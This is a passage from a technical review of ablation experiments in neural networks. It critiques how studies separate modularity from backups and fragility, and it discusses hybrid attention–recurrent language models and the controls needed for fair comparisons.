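One network can also be more sensitive than another to every kind of damage. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained 200 image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different starting weights, data orders and learning rates. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were also more sensitive to ablation than networks trained on true labels, so greater sensitivity can be a sign of memorisation.

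Greater sensitivity to damage can also accompany better performance. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small language models. Longer training had improved the models before the noise was added, but the noise did steadily more damage the longer a model had been trained.

Kerce does not report how well either network predicts new text, so a difference in overall quality could explain some of the result. Ablating the entity heads in the supervised network had little effect on gender (−0.2%), which is some evidence against general fragility. A comparison with random heads would be a better test. Wang used random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the targeted set.

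### Matching heads between networks

Heads 5.4 and 5.5 have the same numbers in both networks, but the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and nothing in training ties a function to a particular head number.

Kerce identified the entity and anchor heads from their attention patterns, but gives one list of heads and does not describe a separate search in the control. There are 90 ways to choose two entity heads and two anchor heads from the six in a layer. If functions end up at random positions, separate searches in the last layers of two networks would produce the same list one time in 90.

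Starting both networks from the same weights would make a match more likely but would not guarantee it. Kwok and colleagues found that their pairs of networks diverged despite identical starting weights, and that reordering the neurons to align each pair did not bring the solutions closer.

Ablating mismatched heads can make equivalent networks look very different. Suppose that in both networks, two of the six heads in the last layer each add 6 percentage points to the probability of the correct answer, and the other four add nothing. A researcher finds the two important heads in the first network, and ablating them lowers the probability by 12 points. Ablating the heads with the same numbers in the second network lowers it by 4 points on average across the possible head orders, and has no effect in 40% of them. On average, the first network looks three times as sensitive, although the two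 differ only in the order of their heads.

The control's results fit this explanation. Ablating heads 5.4 and 5.5 lowered its gender score by 3.3% and its capitalisation score by 0.7%, so the control may simply use these heads for gender.

In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) measured how often each head attended most strongly to the noun that a pronoun referred to. In their own architecture, head 4.3 did so in 48.3% of cases, while head 4.3 in a standard transformer did so in 6.9%. But the standard transformer's best head, 1.5, reached 46.9%. Matching heads by number therefore suggests a sevenfold difference in ability that almost disappears when heads are matched by function. Kerce and Fox report both figures and conclude that the networks differ mainly in where these heads are.

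Researchers can match heads by their behaviour instead. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of the same architecture from different starting weights. They compared the heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts and paired each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer network, the average similarity was close to 1 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The first and last layers were generally more stable than the middle ones.

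This makes it more likely that the last-layer heads in the supervised network have counterparts in the control, though probably with different head numbers. The evidence is indirect, because the copies Bali and colleagues compared all had the same training loss. Two heads that attend to the same tokens may also write different information to the residual stream.

### The strength of the ablation

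Zeroing a head may remove much more from one network than from another. If the gates on heads 5.4 and 5.5 are nearly closed in the control, zeroing these heads changes almost nothing. The small effect would then show that the control does not use the heads, not that it can compensate for their loss. The gate values for the ablated heads would show whether this is the case, but Kerce does not report them.

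Training can also change how far the last layer turns the residual stream. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured this turn for each layer on a scale from 0 (no change of direction) to 1 (a complete reversal). Their *jump rate* is 100 times the increase in this measure from the second-to-last layer to the last. They trained two networks, each with 170 million parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The network trained in 20,000 updates had a jump rate of 1.93, and the one trained in 200,000 updates had a jump rate of 7.24.

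The last layer also sharply changed the direction of the residual stream in LayerSkip, a model trained with a prediction loss at every layer. Per-layer supervision therefore does not necessarily make the last layer's contribution small. But a difference in training can change how much of the computation happens in the last layer, and so how much an ablation removes.

The starting probability matters too, as it did for networks X and Y. If the correct token's logit falls by 0.5, a 50% probability drops by 12.2 percentage points, but a 2% probability drops by only 0.8. The ratio between these drops, about 16, is within the range found by Kerce, who does not report the starting probabilities.

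### Backups in the last layer

The position of the ablated heads also makes the backup explanation less plausible. Only one feed-forward layer, the final normalisation and the final matrix come after them. The other heads in the layer work in parallel, so they cannot respond to the ablation. The control therefore cannot have backup heads that take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

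Self-repair can still occur without a backup if the feed-forward layer stops counteracting the missing signal or normalisation amplifies what remains. Other heads might also duplicate the signal, which would protect the probability of the right answer but not reduce the damage measured in logits.

Evidence from another kind of model suggests that networks can tolerate damage least near the output. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examined *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each feed-forward layer contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. In the model OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the log loss by less than 0.083 in every tested layer up to layer 9, but by 0.431 in layer 15, the last. A Qwen model did not show this pattern. The paper leaves the difference unexplained because three architectures are too few to isolate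 a cause, and a comparison of two networks is even less able to do so.

A joint ablation would test for backups directly. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), which studied transformers trained to sort, removing components of a group one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1%, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss. The joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses only if the group has at most 14 components, since 15 losses averaging 3.1% would add up to 46.5%.

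Kerce ablated heads in pairs but did not report the effect of ablating each head alone, or of ablating a pair together with its suspected backups. Without these results, we can't calculate the interaction between heads that we would need to infer redundancy.

A similar comparison in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* shows that greater sensitivity can have causes other than a lack of compensation. Kerce and Fox multiplied the attention scores by 16, which makes each head focus almost entirely on one token. The loss rose by 27% in a network with isolated heads and by 16% in one whose heads could exchange information through a small set of weights. They attribute the difference to compensation between heads. But the loss rose by 20% in a network whose heads could communicate freely, and by 27% in a version of that network with gates. Adding gates thus raised sensitivity to the same level as isolating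 the heads, without restricting communication between them.

### Greater sensitivity without more separation

Even if per-layer supervision removes backups, the supervised network is not necessarily more modular. Suppose component A contributes 4 logits to the right answer on each of two tasks, and a backup restores 3.5 of them when A is ablated. The table shows the loss from ablating A in this network and in two alternatives.

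| Network | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serves both tasks and has a backup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A serves both tasks and has no backup | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A serves only task 1 and has no backup | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Deleting the backup makes the network eight times as sensitive on both tasks, but the tasks still depend on the same component. They depend on different components only in the third network. A researcher who tested only task 1 could not distinguish the second network from the third.

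The difference between the two losses can also mislead. Suppose A contributes 4 logits to task 1 and 2 to task 2, and the backup restores seven-eighths of each. Ablating A then reduces the logits by 0.5 on task 1 and 0.25 on task 2. Without the backup, it reduces them by 4 and 2. The difference between the losses is 0.25 with the backup and 2 without it, but A is twice as important for task 1 as for task 2 in both cases. A fair comparison should therefore use the ratio of the losses as well as their difference.

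Measured by the ratio, Kerce's entity heads are selective in both networks. In the supervised network, ablating them harms performance on capitalisation about 14 times as much as on gender. In the control, it harms performance on gender about 5 times as much as on capitalisation. The supervised network may be somewhat more selective, but the gap between these ratios is not reliable with 8 and 16 cases. The networks differ more clearly in which task depends on the two heads, but that difference may only reflect how the heads are numbered.

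### Small off-target damage

The supervision study emphasises large damage to the task that the heads serve as evidence for modularity, while Kerce and Fox emphasise small damage to another task. Both are reasonable signs of modularity, but neither is sufficient without the other.

Their *late-fusion* architecture keeps the token stream frozen, limits communication between attention heads, and combines the token and context streams for prediction only at the output. They compared it with a standard transformer and with an *over-constrained* network that also limits communication within the feed-forward layers. All three networks have six layers with six attention heads each and were trained on simple children's stories. But they differ in size, from 13.4 to 22.2 million parameters, and in performance, with a log loss on held-out text of 1.81 for the standard network, 1.91 for late fusion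 and 2.10 for the over-constrained network.

In each network, Kerce and Fox looked for *recency heads*, whose attention to a noun changes when it moves from first to last place in a list. They then suppressed these heads and tested whether the network still distinguished nouns by meaning. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", for example, "it" should refer to the key. The score is the attention from "it" to the tool minus the attention to the container, averaged over 58 prompts. They express the change in this score as Cohen's d:

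d = (average score after suppression − average score before) / pooled standard deviation

| Network | Heads suppressed | Score before | Score after | Share of score lost | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| Standard | 3 | – | – | – | −0.298 |
| Over-constrained | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

Kerce and Fox conclude that late fusion keeps position and meaning separate, because suppressing its recency heads does the least damage to the semantic score. They highlight the contrast between late fusion's −0.158 and −0.672, but the second figure comes from the over-constrained network, which also has a frozen token stream and separates its channels more strictly. The gap between late fusion and the standard transformer is much smaller.

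The late-fusion network also lost a larger share of its semantic preference than the over-constrained one. Its d is smaller partly because its preference was small to begin with and partly because its scores varied more. Dividing each network's change in score by its d gives a standard deviation of about 0.032 for late fusion and 0.020 for the over-constrained network. With a standard deviation of 0.020, the late-fusion d would have been about −0.25.

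The division between recency heads and semantic heads is doubtful. Kerce and Fox list head 4.3, the late-fusion network's best head for linking pronouns to nouns, among the heads that track meaning regardless of position, but its position score is 0.23, well above their threshold of 0.075 for a recency head. Three of the seven recency heads appear on their list of position-independent heads. In the standard transformer, the best head for linking pronouns also counts as a recency head. The experiment therefore suppressed some of the heads most likely to support the supposedly separate task.

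Part of any change in the score may also come simply from dropping the suppressed head from the calculation. Suppressing only the strongest recency head in the late-fusion network raised the score by about 0.002. That head is in the last layer, so removing its output cannot change the attention of any other head. The score therefore seems to include the suppressed head's own attention.

The experiment also lacks a measure of the on-target effect, which is how much suppressing the recency heads reduced the network's dependence on word order. If it hardly reduced that dependence, small damage to the semantic score could mean that the network does not use these heads or has backups for them. The following table shows why the two effects need to appear together:

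| On-target damage | Off-target damage | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Specialised component, or hidden backups for the other task |
| Large | Large | Shared component, general fragility or an ablation that disrupts too much |
| Small | Small | Unused component, backups for both tasks or an ablation that removes too little |
| Small | Large | Component that mainly serves the other task, or backups for the target task only |

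The late-fusion network could belong in the first row or the third. The entity heads in Kerce's control belong in the last row, because ablating them did little damage to capitalisation and more to gender. If we compared only capitalisation, we would put them in the third row, and it would seem possible that both tasks had backups. Only the damage to gender, the off-target task, shows that the control depends on these heads.

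## Attention and recurrent layers in hybrid models

Hybrid language models combine attention layers with *recurrent layers*, which summarise everything read so far in a memory of fixed size. The two kinds of layer are candidate modules known in advance, so an experimenter can remove every layer of one kind and avoid a difficulty in comparing other networks, where heads must be found by their behaviour or matched by number. The two kinds also store information differently, so they could plausibly do different jobs. Ablations show that these models need attention to retrieve exact details from a prompt, but do not rule out that the recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval.

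### Two kinds of memory

For each token, an attention head stores a *key* and a *value*, which is the vector it can pass on. The better a token's key matches the current token's *query* vector, the more weight its value gets. As the text gets longer, the head stores more keys and values, and searching them takes more computation.

A recurrent layer adds every value to a single matrix S instead. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, give this form for Mamba-2, one common design:

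S_t = γ_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

Here k_t, v_t and q_t are the key, value and query at token t, and γ_t controls how much of the old memory is kept. *Linear attention* layers, such as Gated DeltaNet, work in a similar way and count as recurrent layers in this report.

Suppose a prompt lists "cherry = steel" and "mango = wood", and the keys for cherry and mango have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. If the recurrent memory doesn't fade, a query for mango returns the value for "wood" plus 0.3 times the value for "steel". An attention head that multiplies the similarities by 10 before computing its weights gives "wood" 99.9% of the weight. Recurrent memory therefore mixes in more of the other values as similar items accumulate, while attention can pick out one of them.

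Recurrent layers can still retrieve information. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that a few heads perform most of the retrieval in both transformers and purely recurrent models, but that the recurrent heads are weaker. In a pruned transformer, one head of the kind that collects the answer was enough for 98% of the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A pruned recurrent model needed four such heads to reach 86%.

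### Removing attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested three hybrids: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Recurrent layers outnumber attention layers by about two to one in the first two and by seven to one in Jamba. In each prompt, the researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays, then asked the model for it. They ranked the attention heads by how narrowly each focused, kept the most focused ones and zeroed the rest.

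With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the context and the question, a technique designed to help recurrent models recall, did not restore retrieval. Jamba still retrieved almost perfectly with 5 of every 32 heads left, or about 15%. Michalak and Abreu conclude that these models show "complete functional segregation", in which only attention carries out retrieval.

The 15% figure does not hold for all three models, since RecurrentGemma-9B declined steadily as it lost heads. The tests also lacked a control with randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear whether the most focused heads matter more than others.

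A score of 0% could also reflect general damage. In one example, RecurrentGemma-2B without attention repeated "I am a programmer". Michalak and Abreu also ran a narrower, more convincing test on the same model. They left attention intact while the model processed the prompt, then blocked attention only to the hidden sentence while it generated the answer. The score fell from 50.3% to 3.7%. Although the recurrent layers had processed the sentence normally, their memory alone was rarely enough to produce a correct answer.

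Removing all attention from Jamba lowered its score by about 7 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and by about 42 points on MMLU, which is meant to test knowledge. Keeping 5 of every 32 heads limited the MMLU loss to 6 points. Much of the 42-point loss may be a loss of retrieval, which would not count against segregation as a loss of knowledge would. MMLU requires the model to answer with a letter from A to D, which it must look up in the prompt. In another hybrid, Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from gathering information at the last position. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on knowledge tasks without letters stayed at about 70%.

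### Giving recurrent heads time to adapt

If retrieval fails as soon as attention is removed, the recurrent layers do not take over immediately. They might still learn to take over with further training, or they might already do work that retrieval depends on. Michalak and Abreu removed only attention, so they could not detect an AND arrangement, in which retrieval needs both kinds of layer and removing the recurrent layers would also reduce it to 0%.

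In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) built hybrids whose recurrent parts could adapt during training. They zeroed each of the 512 attention heads in the transformer Llama-3.2-1B and measured how much this hurt its ability to look up entries in a list. They kept the heads whose loss hurt this ability most, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate a transformer.

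| Attention heads kept | Lookup accuracy | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of original score | Knowledge tasks, share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 101.9% |

Even after training on 12 billion tokens, the model without attention heads could hardly do the lookup task, though it matched the original on knowledge tasks. This is stronger evidence that retrieval needs attention than any ablation without further training could provide.

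The separation between attention and recurrent heads was still incomplete. In the hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, Bick and colleagues zeroed the heads one at a time and called a head critical if lookup accuracy fell below 70%. Eleven of the attention heads were critical, compared with five of the recurrent heads. But zeroing one of those five recurrent heads cut accuracy to 1.6%, about as much as zeroing the most important attention heads did. The counts also depend on the threshold, and at 80%, 14 attention heads and at least 20 recurrent heads would be critical.

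Single ablations can also miss recurrent heads that back one another up. Shrinking the memory of all the recurrent heads at once avoids this problem. With the same 20 attention heads, reducing the recurrent state size from 64 to 4 lowered lookup accuracy from 99.3% to 72.6% and hardly affected the knowledge tasks. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is not fully separated from the recurrent part of the model. Some of the concentration of retrieval in attention also comes from the design, because they kept the attention heads that were most important for retrieval.

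### Recurrent layers that form the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) provide the most direct evidence against complete segregation. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, they removed recurrent layers from hybrids in the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families and left all attention layers intact. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values.

Removing only the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, so losing either kind of layer can make retrieval fail. This result alone does not show that the first layer has a special role in retrieval. In Qwen3.5-9B, a simple linear map applied to each token separately could replace the first three recurrent layers without reducing retrieval accuracy. Zeroing those layers also severely damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text, raising *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss, from 10.6 to 1,059. This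 is no better than a uniform guess among 1,059 tokens.

A second experiment by Zeng and colleagues provides better evidence. They took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of a group of three recurrent layers at the last position from the first prompt to the second. When they copied the output of the group just before the attention layer that first finds the answer, Qwen3.5-9B answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other group had no effect. The recurrent layers just before that attention layer therefore largely determine what it searches for in the list.

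Yet zeroing the same group left accuracy at 100%. The right answer's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, and the attention layer's focus on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers recovered the answer. A test that measured only accuracy would make the group look irrelevant. The next table compares six Qwen3.5 models, with results averaged over three prompt formats. Zeng and colleagues intervened on one group of recurrent layers in the four smaller models and on several groups together in the other two.

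| Model | Accuracy after ablation | Answers redirected by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

The copying results show that these layers steer retrieval in both the 0.8B and 27B models, although ablation alone suggests that retrieval depends on them only in the smaller one. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference in the 4B and 9B models to a weaker version of the same signal in later recurrent layers, which is enough once the stronger signal is gone. This redundancy within the recurrent layers hides their role in retrieval in ablation tests.

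The computation also worked when swapped between models. Zeng and colleagues replaced the recurrent group in Granite4.0-1B with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using linear maps to translate between the models' activations. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% without a replacement and at most 28% with a linear map alone or a donor group whose recurrent parts were zeroed.

Attention may still retrieve nearly all the information that comes from distant tokens. In small hybrids, Qiao and colleagues limited how far back each kind of layer could read to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the recurrent layers hardly affected predictions on long documents, while limiting attention made them much worse. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding, because the question in their prompts comes at the end. Recurrent layers can form a query from these recent tokens, and attention can use it to search the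 distant ones. Michalak and Abreu's ablations cannot rule out that RecurrentGemma and Jamba work this way.

### Removing each kind of layer in turn

A hybrid might also leave one of its two kinds of layer unused. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) found that transformers converted to hybrids after training could bypass their linear-attention part and rely almost entirely on attention to nearby tokens. *Functional Component Ablation Reveals Specialization Patterns in Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested two small models trained as hybrids from the start. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 linear-attention layers and 6 attention layers. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a Mamba-2 path in parallel.

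| Model | Removed | Log loss, before and after | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention layers | 2.03, 12.50 | 35,200-fold |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 2.03, 6.44 | 82-fold |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 Mamba-2 paths | 1.73, 5.69 | 53-fold |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 attention paths | 1.73, 2.88 | 3.2-fold |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that neither kind of layer is bypassed and that the recurrent layers are the "backbone" of language modelling. The results support the first conclusion, but the second is doubtful for Qwen because the ablation removed three times as many linear-attention layers as attention layers. Perplexity also exaggerates the gap, since it grows exponentially with log loss. Removing the linear-attention layers raised the loss by 10.47, or 0.58 per layer, and removing the attention layers raised it by 4.41, or 0.74 per layer. These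 averages are rough, because the effects of removing layers need not add up. In Falcon, the ablations removed equal numbers of recurrent and attention paths, and losing the recurrent paths still raised the loss 3.4 times as much.

Accuracy was less informative. Removing either kind of layer reduced both models to about chance on MMLU. In Qwen, removing the same number of random layers produced almost the same average score across five benchmarks.

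A smaller ablation in Falcon had more selective effects. Removing either kind of path from the middle third of the blocks lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to about 45%. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 40% to 0% without the attention paths and only to 28% without the recurrent ones. General damage to the model cannot easily explain this difference, although the test had only 50 problems.

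### Unequal interventions

Borobia and colleagues warn against comparing the damage between the two hybrids. In Qwen they skipped whole layers, including the feed-forward part, while in Falcon they zeroed one path and kept the feed-forward part. The 35,200-fold and 53-fold increases therefore come from removing different parts of the network.

When Zeng and colleagues zeroed only the recurrent parts of the first three layers in Qwen3.5-9B, perplexity rose to 1,059. Removing the feed-forward parts as well raised it to about 60,000, 57 times as high. A similar difference in which parts are removed could make Qwen look far more dependent on its recurrent layers than Falcon, even if both relied on them equally.

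### Random layers and layer 0

To check whether the damage in Qwen was specific to the kind of layer, Borobia and colleagues also removed random sets of layers, with five draws for each number. They call the ratio between random and targeted damage "redundancy":

| Layers removed | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 linear-attention layers | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 6.5 |
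| 6 attention layers | 625 | 41,154 | 66 |

One study concludes that attention is much more redundant than linear attention. Removing six random layers gave a mean perplexity 66 times as high as removing the attention layers. But that ratio depends on one of the five random draws, which included layer 0, a linear-attention layer, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350. Without that draw, the ratio falls to 0.56, so removing random layers did less damage than removing attention. Averaging the log loss over all five draws and converting back to perplexity gives a ratio of at most 2. A better control would never remove layer 0, since removing the attention layers leaves it in place.

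Even a reliable ratio would measure only how much one set of layers matters compared with others, not how redundant they are. It would be very high if the six attention layers did nothing.

Borobia and colleagues also removed random layers from a transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing 6 of its 24 layers raised perplexity 640,763-fold, 119 times the 5,401-fold increase in the hybrid. With 18 layers removed, the transformer's increase was 20 times the hybrid's. They attribute the hybrid's resilience to compensation between its two kinds of layer.

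The larger gap is unreliable because the single draw that hit layer 0 raised the hybrid's average about 118-fold. The models also differ in size and generation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining two kinds of layer. The experiment did not test compensation directly, for example by measuring the interaction between neighbouring layers of different kinds. A later version of the paper has the more cautious conclusion that the type of architecture affects how performance degrades. Even that is uncertain, because the experiment compared only one hybrid with one transformer.

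## Controls that tell the two explanations apart

The same ablation can damage task 1 more in network X than in network Y for at least five reasons. X may have a separate pathway for task 1, have fewer backups, or be more fragile in general. Y may not use the ablated component for this task, or the intervention may be stronger in X.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the gap is the extra damage to task 1 in X, and each row assumes that only one explanation is true.

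| Explanation | Damage to other tasks | Random groups of the same size | Components located by function in each network | Ablation together with backups | Interventions of equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathway in X | None in X, some in Y | Little damage in either | Gap remains | Other tasks still survive in X | Gap remains |
| Fewer backups in X | Same proportion in both | Little damage in either | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
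| X fragile in general | More in X | More damage in X | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Component unused or mismatched in Y | Possible in Y | As harmful as the component in Y | Gap shrinks or closes | Component adds no damage in Y | Gap remains |
| Stronger intervention in X | Often more in X | Often more damage in X | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |

Joint ablation is the best test for backups. If task Y has a backup for the component, ablating both should harm Y about as much as task X. The same test helps check whether Y uses a separate pathway, because a task unharmed by the first ablation may have a hidden backup.

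An unused component and a component with backups both do little harm when ablated alone. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) shows one way to tell them apart. In a language model, ablating the unit that separates function words such as "the" from content words changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit of log loss. Deleting the corresponding direction from the layer's output, which removes the signal from every unit that carries it, did 148 times as much harm as deleting a random direction of equal length. The model therefore uses the distinction, but this may be distributed coding, where each unit carries part of the signal, rather than redundancy.

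Ablating random groups would do more damage in X if X were more fragile in general, or if the intervention were stronger there. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter can adjust the ablations until the component's signal falls by the same amount in both networks, or until refitted probes recover the target equally poorly in both.

A network can be both modular and redundant. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, found that small image classifiers trained with dropout had more clustered weights than those trained without it. Dropout also encourages networks to store information in several places, so it may increase both structural modularity and redundancy.

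### Matching the networks

The two networks should start with similar performance, capacity and output margins. Han and colleagues took some of these precautions when they compared domains within a model. Average accuracy was similar across domains, from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language, and they kept only prompt pairs where the model answered both versions correctly.

Keeping only correct answers equalises the networks' accuracy but not their margins. A stricter comparison uses prompts that both networks answer correctly by similar margins and measures the damage from ablation in logits.

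Capacity matters because wider networks often tolerate random ablation better, as Casper and colleagues found. If the networks differ in size, the experimenter can ablate increasing shares of each one and compare how performance changes across the whole range.

Matching two networks on performance can conflict with matching them on amount of training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that, at the end of training, ablating any one head in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters left accuracy at 95%. The minimum number of heads that had to be removed together to destroy an ability grew from one or two in small or early models to three in large models late in training. An earlier checkpoint of the better network could therefore match the other network's performance but lack some of the backup heads. A difference between the networks' ablation results is more convincing if it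 appears both at equal performance and after equal training.

### Several trained copies

Comparing two training methods, X and Y, requires several networks trained with each, because testing on more prompts does not show how much networks trained the same way vary. If the methods do not differ, a single network from X will still be more sensitive to ablation than one from Y half the time. With three networks from each method, every X network will be more sensitive than every Y network by chance in 1 case in 20, and with five from each, in 1 case in 252.

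Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more copies of their digit classifier from different starting weights. On average, the damage from ablating single units was more uneven for the digits 1 and 4 than for 2, which suggests that fewer units specialise in 2. But individual copies departed from this pattern, so a single network could have given a different ranking.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, varied the property of interest during training. They measured how selective each unit in an image classifier was:

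Selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and r is its average for the others. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each strength. In one type of network, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. They argue that single ablations cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, partly because copies of a unit can hide the effect of removing it.

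The same approach would improve a study like Kerce's. Training networks with several strengths of per-layer supervision would show whether sensitivity to ablation changes steadily with the strength of supervision, but not why, because supervision could affect both separation and backups.

### Locating components by function

Researchers should search for the relevant components separately in each network, using the same method and amount of data. The search must also allow for different kinds of component. Looking only at single units would favour Saha and colleagues' softplus network, where 74% of units specialised in one of two tasks, over their tanh network, where only 30% did.

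The final test needs new prompts to remove the bias from choosing the component whose ablation did the most damage, because chance probably inflated that component's measured effect. Suppose that none of 36 heads matters and that noise alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Ablating the top-ranked head will appear to reduce performance by about 2.1 points. In another network with three times as much noise, the apparent reduction will be about 6.4 points.

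*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used separate prompts in this way. It ran four search methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, using 100 prompts per run to find the circuit and different prompts to evaluate it. When the same method found two circuits of equal size, the worse one sometimes scored higher on faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A comparison should therefore include several candidate circuits from each network, not just the most faithful one.

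Repeating the circuit search after an ablation can reveal backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models used to process whether something is alive, then ran the same search again. The best new circuits had a faithfulness near zero, so the search found no compact second circuit. However, this test could miss a backup for one step if that backup depended on the other steps, because removing the whole circuit would disable it too.

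### Random groups of equal size and layer

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method for comparing candidate modules with random groups:

1. Represent the network as a graph, connecting units according to their weights or the correlation of their activity.
2. Divide the graph into clusters with strong internal connections, then split each cluster by layer.
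3. Ablate each resulting group and measure the loss of accuracy, both overall and for each class.
4. Do the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
5. Rank the real group among the random ones and combine the ranks across the network.

The last step uses the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

Here n is the number of groups and p_i is group i's percentile, which is low for groups whose ablation does the most damage. A group can have any of 20 ranks, with percentiles from 0.025 to 0.975. If all ranks are equally likely, F averages 0.98.

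F can be high without most groups being important. If half the groups rank first and half rank last, F is 1.86. Hod and colleagues therefore also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from the real group and μ is the average damage from its random groups. The measure equals 1 when x and μ are equal.

The table gives the results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. The class range is the largest loss for any class minus the smallest, so a high value suggests that a group matters more for some classes than for others.

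| Network and images | F, overall loss | Effect, overall loss | F, class range | Effect, class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Across five networks and four ways of clustering, F for the overall loss was always above 0.98, but the effect measure was below 1 in 13 of the 20 cases. Some clusters are therefore unusually important, although the typical cluster often matters no more than a random group. The effect measure for class range was below 1 in all 20 cases, so these ablations provide little evidence that clusters specialise in classes. Hod and colleagues found better evidence that clusters specialise in visual features,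 but they found it using images designed to activate each cluster rather than ablations.

Redundancy can also make a cluster look important. Suppose ten units in a layer of 100 each carry a copy of the same signal, any one copy is enough for the function, and the clustering puts all ten units in one group. Ablating that group destroys the function, but a random group of ten would contain every copy only about once in 17 trillion draws.

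To test this objection, Hod and colleagues trained the VGG network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should leave fewer copies. The effect measures for overall loss rose from 0.68–0.96 to 0.99–1.05, so copies are probably not the only reason that clusters matter. But the rise also means the score depends on how the network was trained, so a higher score in one of two networks could reflect fewer copies outside the clusters rather than more specialisation inside them.

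Filan and colleagues also used random groups in joint ablations. After ablating one group, they compared the damage from ablating a second with the damage from ablating each of 50 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The comparison shows whether the second group matters specifically or whether any further ablation would do as much harm.

Matching only the number of components removed is a weaker control. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrained language models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Removing the condensed circuit for the Mary–John task lowered accuracy to 0.52, while removing the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. In the condensed circuits, 15% of connections mattered individually, compared with none in circuits found without retraining. This shows that retraining made single connections more important, but not that it separated this task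 from others.

### Networks with planted structure

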